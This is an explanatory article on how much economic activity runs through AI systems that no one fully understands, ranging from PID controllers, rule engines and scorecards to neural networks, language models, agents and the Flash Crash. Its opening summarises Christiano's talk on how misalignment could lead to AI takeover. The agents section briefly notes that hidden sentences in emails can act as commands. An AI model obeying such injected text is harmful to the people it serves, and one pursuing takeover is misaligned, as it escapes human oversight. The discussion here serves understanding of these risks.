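# How much of the economy is run by AI systems that no one fully understands

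## What does it mean for part of the economy to be run by systems no one fully understands?

Companies and public bodies hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that vary widely in how well people understand them. A warehouse may reorder stock with a one-line rule and answer customers with a neural network, a web of billions of adjustable numbers. The network's makers can test it but cannot fully explain it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the risks of advanced AI, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) described a world where AI systems "of all sorts of shapes and sizes" do much of the work. Some of these systems compute a simple function that people understand, and others are more complicated. He expects the complicated ones to spread until very few humans understand the domains that matter most.

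Christiano most likely spoke on 27 February 2023, at the first Alignment Workshop, a meeting on how to make AI systems do what people intend. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023), the event's own page, lists the dates as 27 and 28 February and the attendance as 80 machine-learning researchers. The organisers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, according to their post *alignment workshop talks*. The transcript is dated 26 February, but the website that published it dates the second day's talks to the 27th, so its dates are probably a day early.

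Christiano gave this description after an audience member asked whether to imagine AI as very clever little green men who can be plugged into a phone or a car factory. He called that a reasonable image, then added the point about shapes and sizes. He was sketching a future in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and handle complicated litigation. He thought yearly doubling could bring this future fairly soon, but he offered no measurement of the present mix. He also called his conclusions speculative, with a likelihood in the "tens of percent", and the dangers he drew from the mix depend on further assumptions about what such systems would try to do.

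Christiano acknowledged that most people already don't understand most of what happens around them. If he saw an Amazon warehouse, he would guess only that it somehow delivers things. He didn't think this was bad in itself, since somebody presumably knows why the shelves are where they are. But in the world he expects, "there is no human who knows what's going on really". One reason is that AI systems will have seen far more data about their domain than any person has. Another is that AI may take over the job of deploying systems, which today often requires people to understand them quite well. When someone in the audience objected, he conceded that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each.

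### Programmed systems and trained systems

In ordinary software, a person writes the instructions. Suppose a shop's program orders 100 more boxes of sun cream whenever fewer than 40 remain. Anyone who reads that instruction can work out what the program will do at any stock level. They can also see where it will go wrong, because it follows the same rule in October as in June.

A trained system starts from examples instead. A minimal one might forecast next week's sales by multiplying this week's by a number *w*, which starts at 1. If the shop sells 100 boxes one week and 120 the next, the forecast is 20 too low, so the training procedure raises *w* a little. It repeats this with other pairs of weeks until the errors stop shrinking. Nobody chose the final value of *w*, but a person can still interpret it. A value of 1.1 means that sales grow by about a tenth each week.

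Neural networks are trained by much the same procedure, but with vastly more numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that data pass through layers of connected units, and when the output is wrong, the procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. Large models have billions or trillions of weights and spread information across many units at once. Unlike *w*, no single weight has a meaning one could read off.

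This is why training can produce a working system without an explanation of how it works. The procedure checks the error and keeps whatever settings reduce it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers have every number in the network and can watch every multiplication, which makes it much easier to inspect than a brain, but they lack a description a person could follow of what all the multiplications accomplish.

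Christiano expected one form of training to widen the gap. In this method, a system proposes actions, people carry them out and score the results, and training makes the system more likely to propose actions that score well. He argued that the less time people have to understand a domain, the more they will rely on this method. He compared it to selecting an organism for fitness without looking at how it makes decisions.

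Training does not always end in opacity, though. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It has three rules. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everybody else it predicts none. No person wrote those rules. An algorithm found them in data from Florida by searching for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

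*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search therefore favours lists short enough to read, whereas the usual training of a large network has no comparable penalty for being unreadable.

### What "understanding" can mean

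Someone can know what a system is for but little else about it. Christiano said that a data centre feels to him rather like a biological organism. When something damages it, it recovers, and he doesn't really follow how, but he has "some sense of the telos", or purpose. A manager who buys a fraud detector usually knows at least what it is for.

People can often predict what a system will do from experience alone. If a network has read ten thousand X-ray images with few mistakes, it will probably do well on the next hundred of the same sort. But the prediction can fail if the new images differ in some way that matters to the network. Rudin recounts a case in which researchers noticed that their network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the type of machine rather than the patient. Such a network can score well for years in one hospital and do much worse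 when the hospital buys new equipment.

Explaining a system's mechanism means saying which features of the input produce the output, and by what steps. Such an explanation supports predictions about untested situations, which a record of past performance does not. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, with one relying on a shortcut that fails in new situations where the features used by the other still work.

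The terms "well understood" and "opaque" refer to this last, most demanding sense. People can derive and explain a well-understood system's outputs from its rules or formula, so they can predict where it will fail. People can observe and test an opaque system's outputs, but no one, including its makers, can fully explain its inner workings. They may still understand some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, not that they know nothing about the process. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which people can see how all the variables act together to models under only light constraints, such as a guarantee that the output rises when one input does. Any estimate of the opaque share depends on where people draw the line on that spectrum, and reasonable people could draw it in different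 places.

### Opaque to whom?

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how its system works to protect itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people can't read code. The third is the nature of the method, because machine learning optimises over a great many quantities at once, while people reason with a handful and want each to mean something. Rudin cites an old psychological estimate that a person can handle at most about seven items, give or take two. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes this third source as a "cognitive mismatch", meaning that the system's reasoning cannot be put in terms people can understand.

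Burrell separated the three because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to AI governance. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) describes some of the remedies. Better education helps with lack of expertise, as do independent experts who advise the people affected by a decision. Secrecy is hard to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. Where the method itself is the problem, the main remedy is to switch to a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate. Rudin disputes that loss of accuracy for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

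COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, shows why the source of opacity matters. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its vendor keeps the formula secret, so judges and defendants cannot see how it reaches a score. The vendor may well understand it, however, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. Publication would help far less with a large neural network, which even its developer cannot explain.

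Many businesses now meet all three sources in one product, for example when they rent a large language model, the main kind of foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data and then used for many tasks). The developer keeps much of what it knows about the training data and internal tests to itself, and the business may employ nobody who could understand that information anyway. If the developer published everything and the business hired experts, the business would still know only as much as the developer, and even the developer doesn't fully understand the inner workings of such models, which "remain poorly understood" according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Strictly, the phrase "no one fully understands" refers to this remaining gap.

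The line between the two cases is less sharp than this suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a competent person may understand in principle how a machine works and still be unable to examine all of it, because it has too many connections. As a system grows, the share of it that an expert can examine gradually shrinks.

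### What counts as "running" something

A system may advise a person, who then decides. It may make the decision and wait for a person to approve it, or it may act alone. More detailed scales of automation have existed for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, systems in which a foundation model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Each level is named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant provides expertise and preferences, but the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs consent; one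 example is Devin, an agent that writes software. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. An agent with an approver does not fit neatly into the simpler scheme, because it waits for permission on some steps and acts alone on the rest.

In practice, these roles may differ from what an organisation writes down. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how to stop approvers from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. People also tend to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. A system that only advises can still strongly influence a decision. COMPAS only advises the judge, but its score ignores how serious the current crime is. The judge has to account for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

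### Three ways to measure a share

"How much" needs a unit. One can count systems, or the tasks and decisions they handle, or the economic value that passes through them. An invented firm shows how far apart the answers can lie. It sells garden tools by mail and uses four automated systems, with these monthly figures:

| System | Status | Decisions | Money that passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for reordering stock | Well understood | 1,900 | £300,000 |
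| Table for pricing postage | Well understood | 10,000 | £40,000 |
| Points-based scorecard for trade credit | Well understood | 100 | £140,000 |
| Language-model chatbot that answers customers and grants small refunds | Opaque | 28,000 | £20,000 |
| **Total** | | **40,000** | **£500,000** |

Opaque systems make up 25% of this firm's systems, but they make 70% of its automated decisions and handle 4% of the value. It would be accurate to report either that AI no one understands handles most of the firm's automated decisions or that it handles almost none of the money.

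If the firm replaces the reordering rule with a neural network that forecasts demand and places the orders, the opaque share of systems rises to 50% and that of decisions to only about 75%, but the share of value jumps from 4% to 64%. However, if the firm's buyer actually reads each order before approving it, the opaque systems that act without human approval still move just £20,000.

Even with the unit settled, the result depends on what is counted. A postage table arguably isn't AI, and removing it from the original four would raise the opaque share of decisions from 70% to 93% without any change in what the firm does. Counting systems is also difficult when one language model answers customers, writes product descriptions and sorts complaints. It is one model but three use cases (single applications of AI in an organisation). The two counts differ considerably in practice, because, as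 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, a small number of foundation models underpin a wide array of applications.

Value is the hardest of the three to measure. The new forecasting network handles £300,000 of orders a month, but it may earn the firm only a few thousand pounds more than the old rule did. Either figure could be called its value, but the first measures how much business depends on the network and the second measures how much it contributes. The opaque systems' share also depends on which total is used. If the firm's staff handle another £500,000 of business each month without AI, the opaque systems handle 64% of the money that goes through automated systems but 32% of the money that goes through the firm. A claim about the economy needs the second kind of total, which includes all the work people still do themselves.

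## Which AI systems are at work, and how well is each kind understood?

Each of the invented firm's four systems was clearly either well understood or opaque. Real systems cover a wider range, and you can seldom tell from a product's name which kind it uses. Early versions of autocorrect, for example, looked words up in a list of common misspellings. Advanced ones predict what a person means to type from dictionaries, from what all users type and from that person's own habits, according to the White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the US president's 2024 economic report. Anyone can check the list by reading it, but checking the predictions takes far more work.

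### Feedback controllers

A feedback controller measures one quantity and adjusts another to keep the first near a target. The most common type is the PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. Åström and Hägglund (2019), control engineers at Lund University, list phones, vehicles, heating, ventilation and machine tools among its uses, and offer "an educated guess" that billions of control loops are installed each year. Plants and buildings rely on PID controllers for many small decisions, though many people would not call them AI. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites older surveys that found them in more than 90% of industrial control loops.

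The formula is:

*u = K × (e + (1/Tᵢ) × ∫e dt + T_d × de/dt)*

Here *e* is the error (the target minus the measured value), and *u* is the controller's output, such as how far to open a valve. The first term depends on the current error, the second on the error that has built up over time, and the third on how fast the error is changing. An engineer sets *K*, *Tᵢ* and *T_d*.

Suppose an office is at 18 °C and the target is 21 °C, so the error is 3 °C. The accumulated error is 30 degree-minutes, and the room is warming by 0.1 degrees a minute. With *K* = 10, *Tᵢ* = 15 minutes and *T_d* = 5 minutes, the controller computes 10 × (3 + 30/15 − 5 × 0.1) = 45 and opens the heating valve to 45%. It then takes a new reading and repeats the calculation.

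Because the formula is so short, engineers can work out in advance how it will go wrong. If someone leaves a window open on a cold morning, the valve opens fully, the room stays cold and the accumulated error keeps growing. If that error has reached 480 degree-minutes by the time the room gets back to 21 °C, the second term alone works out to a valve opening of 320%, so the valve stays fully open and the room overheats. If the room settles at 23 °C, the accumulated error takes two and a half hours to fall far enough for the valve to begin closing.

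Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by limiting how far the error can accumulate. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared PID controllers with more elaborate ones, and a PID controller with this protection was among the better performers. A controller that plans ahead using a model of the plant performed better, but the PID controller needed only three parameters.

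In buildings, problems often lie in the equipment around the formula. Sensors drift, valves stick and control sequences depart from the design. A controller whose sensor reads two degrees too low will overheat the building even though it follows its formula exactly. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on fault reports for more than 60,000 pieces of heating and cooling equipment. On any given day, 40% of the units that condition and circulate the air had a reported fault. The reports came from monitoring software, though early results from site visits suggested that it was generally accurate.

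### Rule engines

A rule engine applies conditions and calculations that people wrote down. In March 2026 the US tax authority, the IRS, released a new Tax Withholding Estimator, which estimates what people will owe at the end of the year. According to its engineering lead in Unplanned Obsolescence's *XML is a Cheap DSL* (2026), the program stores tax law as a long list of named facts, each with a rule for computing it from others. "Total owed", for example, is total tax minus total payments. Another rule subtracts certain credits from the tax but never lets the result fall below zero, so $6,000 of such credits would reduce a $5,000 tax to $0.

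The final figure depends on hundreds of intermediate values. The program keeps all of them, so a user who doubts the answer can trace it back step by step to what they typed in. The same engine powered Direct File, the IRS's earlier filing service. Economic Security Project's *Direct File fact graph and a new way of building civic technology* explains that the engine could also draw inferences from incomplete information there.

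Rule engines fail when someone writes a bad rule or applies a good one where it doesn't fit. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme failed half a million people in this way. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would correctly report no income while on benefits. But their average for the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treated them as having under-reported and raised a debt.

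The Australian Computer Society's article *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The averaging broke social security law. Anyone could have found the error by hand, and critics did find it. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A system can therefore be well understood and still do great harm if the people in charge don't act on what they know.

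### Scorecards and single decision trees

Lenders have long used scorecards to decide who gets credit. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. Unlike the tax rules, the points usually come from data. The lender takes past borrowers, records whether each one repaid, and fits a formula called logistic regression:

*probability of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …*

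Each *x* describes one characteristic. As MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* explains, the lender first sorts borrowers into groups, such as age bands, and gives each group a "weight of evidence" that measures how well the group separates good borrowers from bad. If 10% of good borrowers but 25% of bad ones use more than 70% of their credit limits, that group's weight of evidence is ln(0.10/0.25), or about −0.92. The fitting procedure then chooses the constant *a* and the multipliers *b*.

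The number *z* is the logarithm of the odds of repaying. Lenders convert it to points because points are easier to read. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives a typical scale on which 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 and every further 20 points doubles the odds. That works out as:

*score = 487.1 + 28.85 × z*

If the multiplier for credit use is 1, being in the "over 70%" group lowers a borrower's score by 28.85 × 0.92, or about 26 points. A lender that spreads the constant part of the score evenly over three characteristics might start each at 196 points, so this group gets 170 points for credit use.

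Now suppose a woman in the US applies for $8,000 to repair her roof, from a lender that approves scores of 580 or more. The scorecard is invented, but it works in the usual way:

| Characteristic | Her group | Her points | Best possible | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | Over 70% | 170 | 210 | 40 |
| Missed payments in past two years | One | 190 | 215 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 to 10 years | 195 | 205 | 10 |
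| **Total** | | **555** | **630** | **75** |

Her 555 points correspond to odds of about 10.5 to 1, or a 9% chance that she won't repay. The lender refuses her application, and US law requires it to give her the "principal reasons". These must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out. The rules allow more than one way of choosing the reasons, and a simple one is to rank the factors by how many points she lost on each.

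The loan officer can therefore tell the applicant that her balances are too high for her limits and that she missed a payment, and exactly how many points each took off her score. The officer can also tell her that she would have scored 595 and got the loan if she had been using less than 30% of her limits. Every other applicant with the same three answers gets the same score. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a textbook chapter, argues that scorecards remain in use because they are statistically sound, cheap to run, and easy to audit and to explain in a refusal letter.

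But these scorecards are rigid. High credit use lowers the score by 26 points whether the borrower has never missed a payment or missed one last month, because the score adds up the points for each characteristic separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that fitting the multipliers takes the other characteristics into account, but the weight of evidence does not depend on the rest of the applicant's record. The points also go out of date when borrowers change. A lender can anticipate both weaknesses and check for them.

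A single decision tree can handle such combinations. It is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The first question in a lender's tree might be whether an applicant uses more than 70% of her credit limits. If she does, the next is about missed payments; if not, it is about how old her accounts are. Every path ends in a group of past borrowers, whose repayment record determines the prediction. The training procedure tries many possible questions and keeps those that best separate the borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. The loan officer can explain a refusal by reading out the questions and the applicant's answers.

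A tree's weaknesses are also fairly easy to see. An applicant using 71% of her credit limits may get a quite different answer from one using 69%. If the tree has too many branches, each group contains only a handful of past borrowers and the prediction depends on luck. A few changes in the data can then produce a different tree.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Boosting reduces that instability by adding up many small trees. The first tree makes a rough prediction. The procedure then trains a second tree on the errors that remain, adds a fraction of its correction and carries on, often for hundreds of rounds:

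*z = starting value + tree₁ + tree₂ + … + tree₅₀₀*

The method suits data arranged in columns. It was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*.

In the loan example, the boosted trees might give these values of *z*, with the age of the applicant's oldest account held fixed. The lender's cut-off of 25 to 1 corresponds to a *z* of 3.2.

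| | Low credit use | High credit use |
|---|---|---|
| **No missed payment** | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| **One missed payment** | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The applicant's *z* is 2.2, so the lender refuses again. Her *z* is 1.6 below the best case, but how much of that is due to each factor depends on the order in which they are added. If high credit use is added first, it lowers *z* by 0.3 and the missed payment then lowers it by 1.3, which makes the missed payment the main reason. If the missed payment is added first, it lowers *z* by 0.5 and high credit use then lowers it by 1.1, which makes credit use the main reason, although the model and her record are the same. Half of the drop occurs only because the two factors are combined, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide that half between them. Standard explanation methods average over the possible orders, which is sensible but only a convention.

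An officer can mention both factors when there are only two, but when there are 60 the lender has to pick a few for the letter, and the choice of convention can determine which ones the applicant reads. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* adds that a familiar bad sign such as high credit use does not explain a refusal by itself, because in boosted trees its effect can vary with payment history, the age of the file and other characteristics.

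The officer can still rerun the model on an altered file. In this case, the applicant would have got the loan with either lower credit use or a clean payment record. This answer is exact because the model always gives the same output for the same input. But the officer can't state the lender's general policy, because it consists of several hundred trees, and high credit use may appear in half of them, each time alongside something else.

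Boosted trees fall between well understood and opaque. Their makers can see every split and trace any single output, but they can't understand the whole model well enough to predict where it will fail. They do know some general weaknesses, such as trees' inability to extend a trend beyond their data. If an applicant has twice the debt of any past borrower, the model treats that debt as if it were the same as the most indebted past borrower's. A small boosted model with a few dozen shallow trees is much easier to check than a large one, and may count as well understood.

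### Neural networks trained for one task

Each unit in a neural network does arithmetic much like a scorecard's. It multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. A common type then replaces any negative total with zero:

*output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

A scorecard computes one such sum, and each of its inputs has a name. A network passes its results to another layer of units, which combine them again, and so on, so that by the third or fourth layer a unit is adding up quantities that have no names.

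The same design is used for very different jobs. A card-fraud network might take in the amount of a payment, the type of shop and the time since the last purchase, and return an estimated probability of fraud. A medical-imaging network takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns the probability of, say, a fracture. A speech network takes in short slices of sound and returns words. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of financial firms had at least begun piloting AI for fraud detection. Some of those firms may be using boosted trees, which can also detect fraud, rather than neural networks.

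The makers of such a network can describe its training data and design, and can measure how often it is wrong. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a network catches 90 of them but also flags 999 honest payments (1% of them). The bank knows that only about one flag in twelve is correct, but it has to investigate to find out which. It may also be unable to tell an honest customer why the network flagged her holiday booking.

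The bank also can't tell from an error rate where next year's errors will fall, because fraudsters deliberately change their methods and new frauds may not resemble the training data. According to the White House chapter, prediction models can be both highly confident and wrong when the data is poor. Shortcuts are another danger. Researchers could notice the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" because the word was visible in the images, but a shortcut based on faint differences in texture would be much harder to spot.

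### Foundation models

A large language model is also a neural network, but it is trained to predict text. It breaks the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this a few hundred times to answer an email. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Nobody programs it to answer emails, summarise contracts or write code, because users can set these tasks in plain words.

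This flexibility explains much of the recent spread. Among the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 71% were adopting generative AI. Customer support and software engineering, which both suit language models well, were among the most common uses of AI, and about three-quarters of firms were at least piloting each. The survey relied on self-reports from 203 young financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, so the figures probably reflect keen adopters more than finance as a whole.

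The flexibility also makes a foundation model harder to test for reliability than a network with one job. A hospital can test a fracture detector on images like those it will be used on, but a developer can't test a language model on everything that millions of users will ask, and small changes of wording can change the answer. The most familiar failure is the hallucination, a fluent statement that is false. In the same survey, 70% of the firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a top risk, though this figure doesn't show how often they occur.

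Suppose the lender now gives a language model the applicant's whole file, including her credit record, six months of bank statements and a letter about the roof. The lender asks it to approve or refuse the loan and give its reasons. The model recommends refusal, citing high balances and a recent missed payment. This explanation reads like the scorecard's and may be correct. But the model wrote it by predicting what comes next, as it does with all text, and that process does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that affected the decision. The model may have reacted to a few payments to a betting site, or to clumsy English in the letter.

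The officer can also experiment with this model. If it refuses the loan in nine runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten after the officer deletes the missed payment, the missed payment evidently matters in this file. But the officer learns little from this about the next applicant, whose letter and bank statements will differ in many ways. There are no points to add up, and it isn't clear what the "factors actually scored" would be when the input is 40 pages of text. The officer could pass the model's explanation on to the applicant but couldn't vouch for it, so it is hard to see how a lender using such a system alone could be confident of meeting the legal duty.

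### AI agents

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and writes out an action to take. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model indicates that the goal is complete or some limit stops it.

For example, a customer might report that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, finds that the courier marked it as delivered, requests the delivery photo, compares the house number with the address and issues a refund. The White House chapter uses a refund to illustrate how predictions can lead to actions. In customer service, a language model might refund the customer as well as answer them.

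Firms have adopted agents quickly. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of the financial firms were using or testing them, although 29% were still running pilots and only 23% had gone further.

An agent often leaves a better record than a plain language model, because its software can log every action. If an agent handles a delivery complaint, for example, a manager can see that it requested a photo and then paid the customer. The log doesn't show why the agent accepted the customer's account over the courier's, because that choice took place inside the model.

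An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 50-step task without error only about 36% of the time. Agents do catch some of their errors, so the real figure may be higher, but they can also build on a mistake for an hour before anyone looks. Unlike most ordinary programs, an agent receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a customer's email can act as a command. Developers train against this, but they can't work out from the model's weights which sentences will still act as commands.

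### Complexity and opacity are different things

The systems have become both larger and harder to explain, but a larger system is not always harder to explain. The IRS estimator calculates hundreds of intermediate values, and a patient person can check them all. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, describes much smaller systems that proved hard to explain.

ARC's researchers trained small neural networks to report the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task a programmer could code in a few lines. They then tried to derive how often each network would be right from its weights, without running it on examples. They succeeded for a network with 10 weights that handles lists of two numbers. By working through every case in its arithmetic, they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. They also believe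 they more or less understand a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three. But the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for larger networks they had to look for some structure.

The researchers partly explained a network of 432 weights that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One of its 16 internal units roughly stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and a few others do similar jobs. The researchers worked out what five of the units do but got stuck on the remaining 11, most of which are more densely connected. They also built a network by hand, on the same principle, that is right 99% of the time. They couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in the handmade one, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task.

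ARC's standard is strict, and a business could make good use of a much looser explanation. The failure to explain the 432-weight model also dates from January 2026, and at least one reader has since tried to interpret it, in a reply titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. Still, the model is tiny compared with commercial language models, which have billions of weights.

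One can trace every step in both the tax program and this network, but the tax program is easier to understand because its intermediate values have known meanings. Each step produces a named quantity, such as "total refundable credits", which an accountant can compare with the law. The network's ninth unit produces 0.37, and there is nothing to compare it with. Adding a thousand rules to a tax program makes it slower and more expensive to check, and large programs do surprise their owners, especially when several interact. But each rule still has a purpose that somebody could look up, unlike a weight in the network.

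### Products that combine several kinds

Most products on the market contain more than one of these systems. The White House chapter describes the typical arrangement as a prediction that feeds into ordinary automation. A fraud-detection network returns a probability, and a fixed rule blocks the payment if that probability exceeds 0.9. In a refinery, an advanced controller may choose the target temperatures while PID controllers hold them. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* recommends a similar division, with PID for most everyday control and learned controllers for the more complex decisions above it. Language models are also usually built into other software. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows built on another company's foundation model.

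Fixed rules can make an opaque component much safer to use. Suppose a shop's chatbot may grant refunds of up to $50, and the payment software processes at most 200 a day. The shop can then lose at most $10,000 a day to bad refunds, and nobody needs to understand the language model to know this. But the shop can't tell from these limits which customers will get refunds or whether the chatbot will treat them fairly. The product is well understood in one respect and opaque in another, so it is hard to classify as either understood or not understood.

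The opaque step can also come at the beginning of a process. A lender might sensibly decide not to let a language model judge applicants, and use it only to read their bank statements and fill in the scorecard. Suppose the applicant with the leaky roof never missed a payment. Her bank charged her a late fee by mistake and refunded it the next day, but the model recorded the fee as a missed payment. The scorecard takes off 25 points, so she scores 555 instead of the 580 she needed. The loan officer can show her every step of the calculation, but will confidently and wrongly tell her that she lost the loan partly because she missed a payment.

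## Can systems that are each understood add up to something no one understands?

A misread bank statement can spoil a scorecard that everyone understands, and two simple systems can cause trouble together even when both work exactly as designed. Suppose the garden-tool firm sells shears for £20. Every morning it resets the price to 99.5% of a rival shop's latest price, to be slightly cheaper. The rival has better reviews, so every evening it sets its own price 20% above the firm's. Either rule would be sensible against a shop with fixed prices. Together they multiply the price by 0.995 × 1.2 = 1.194 every day, so the shears cost about £118 after ten days and more than £4,000 after thirty.

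Anyone who saw both rules could quickly work this out, but each shop sees only its own. An auditor who visited the shops one at a time would record two well-understood systems. Real markets contain many more rules, their owners mostly keep them secret, and some of the rules change as they learn.

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market rapidly fell and recovered. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish their reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

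At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of waiting buy orders for E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.

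The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order ran out. After a minute with 50,000 contracts traded, for example, it would try to sell 4,500. The program completed the whole order in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

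Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. Under the rule, this extra volume triggered faster selling, although much of it came from traders passing contracts on. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

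A simplified calculation shows why such a rule can run away. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in total, as other programs pass it along:

*next minute's sales = 0.09 × (unrelated trading + k × this minute's sales)*

If unrelated trading is 20,000 contracts a minute and *k* is 5, the program's sales settle at about 3,270 a minute. If *k* is 12, the second term alone is 8% larger than the previous minute's sales, and sales keep growing until the order runs out. Sales settle only if *k* is below 1/0.09, or about 11. The fund company could see the 9% in its own settings, but *k* depended on other traders' programs and could change from one minute to the next.

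By 2:45 there were few outside buyers left. In 14 seconds the high-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The E-Mini price dropped another 1.7%. Meanwhile other firms were buying the cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

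Trading in many individual shares then broke down too. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Many systems paused at about the same time, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers post far from the market price because they must always quote something. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

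Share indices had fallen 5% to 6% within minutes, on top of an earlier loss of more than 4%. CNNMoney (2010) put the paper loss at about $1 trillion. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

The sell rule, the five-second stop, the firms' pauses and the stub quotes would all count as well understood. Outsiders didn't understand the high-frequency programs as well, because their owners kept them secret, but there is good evidence that these programs didn't malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before, including the accounts involved. They found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they would not have absorbed an order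 for 75,000. Someone who had inspected the programs on 5 May would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

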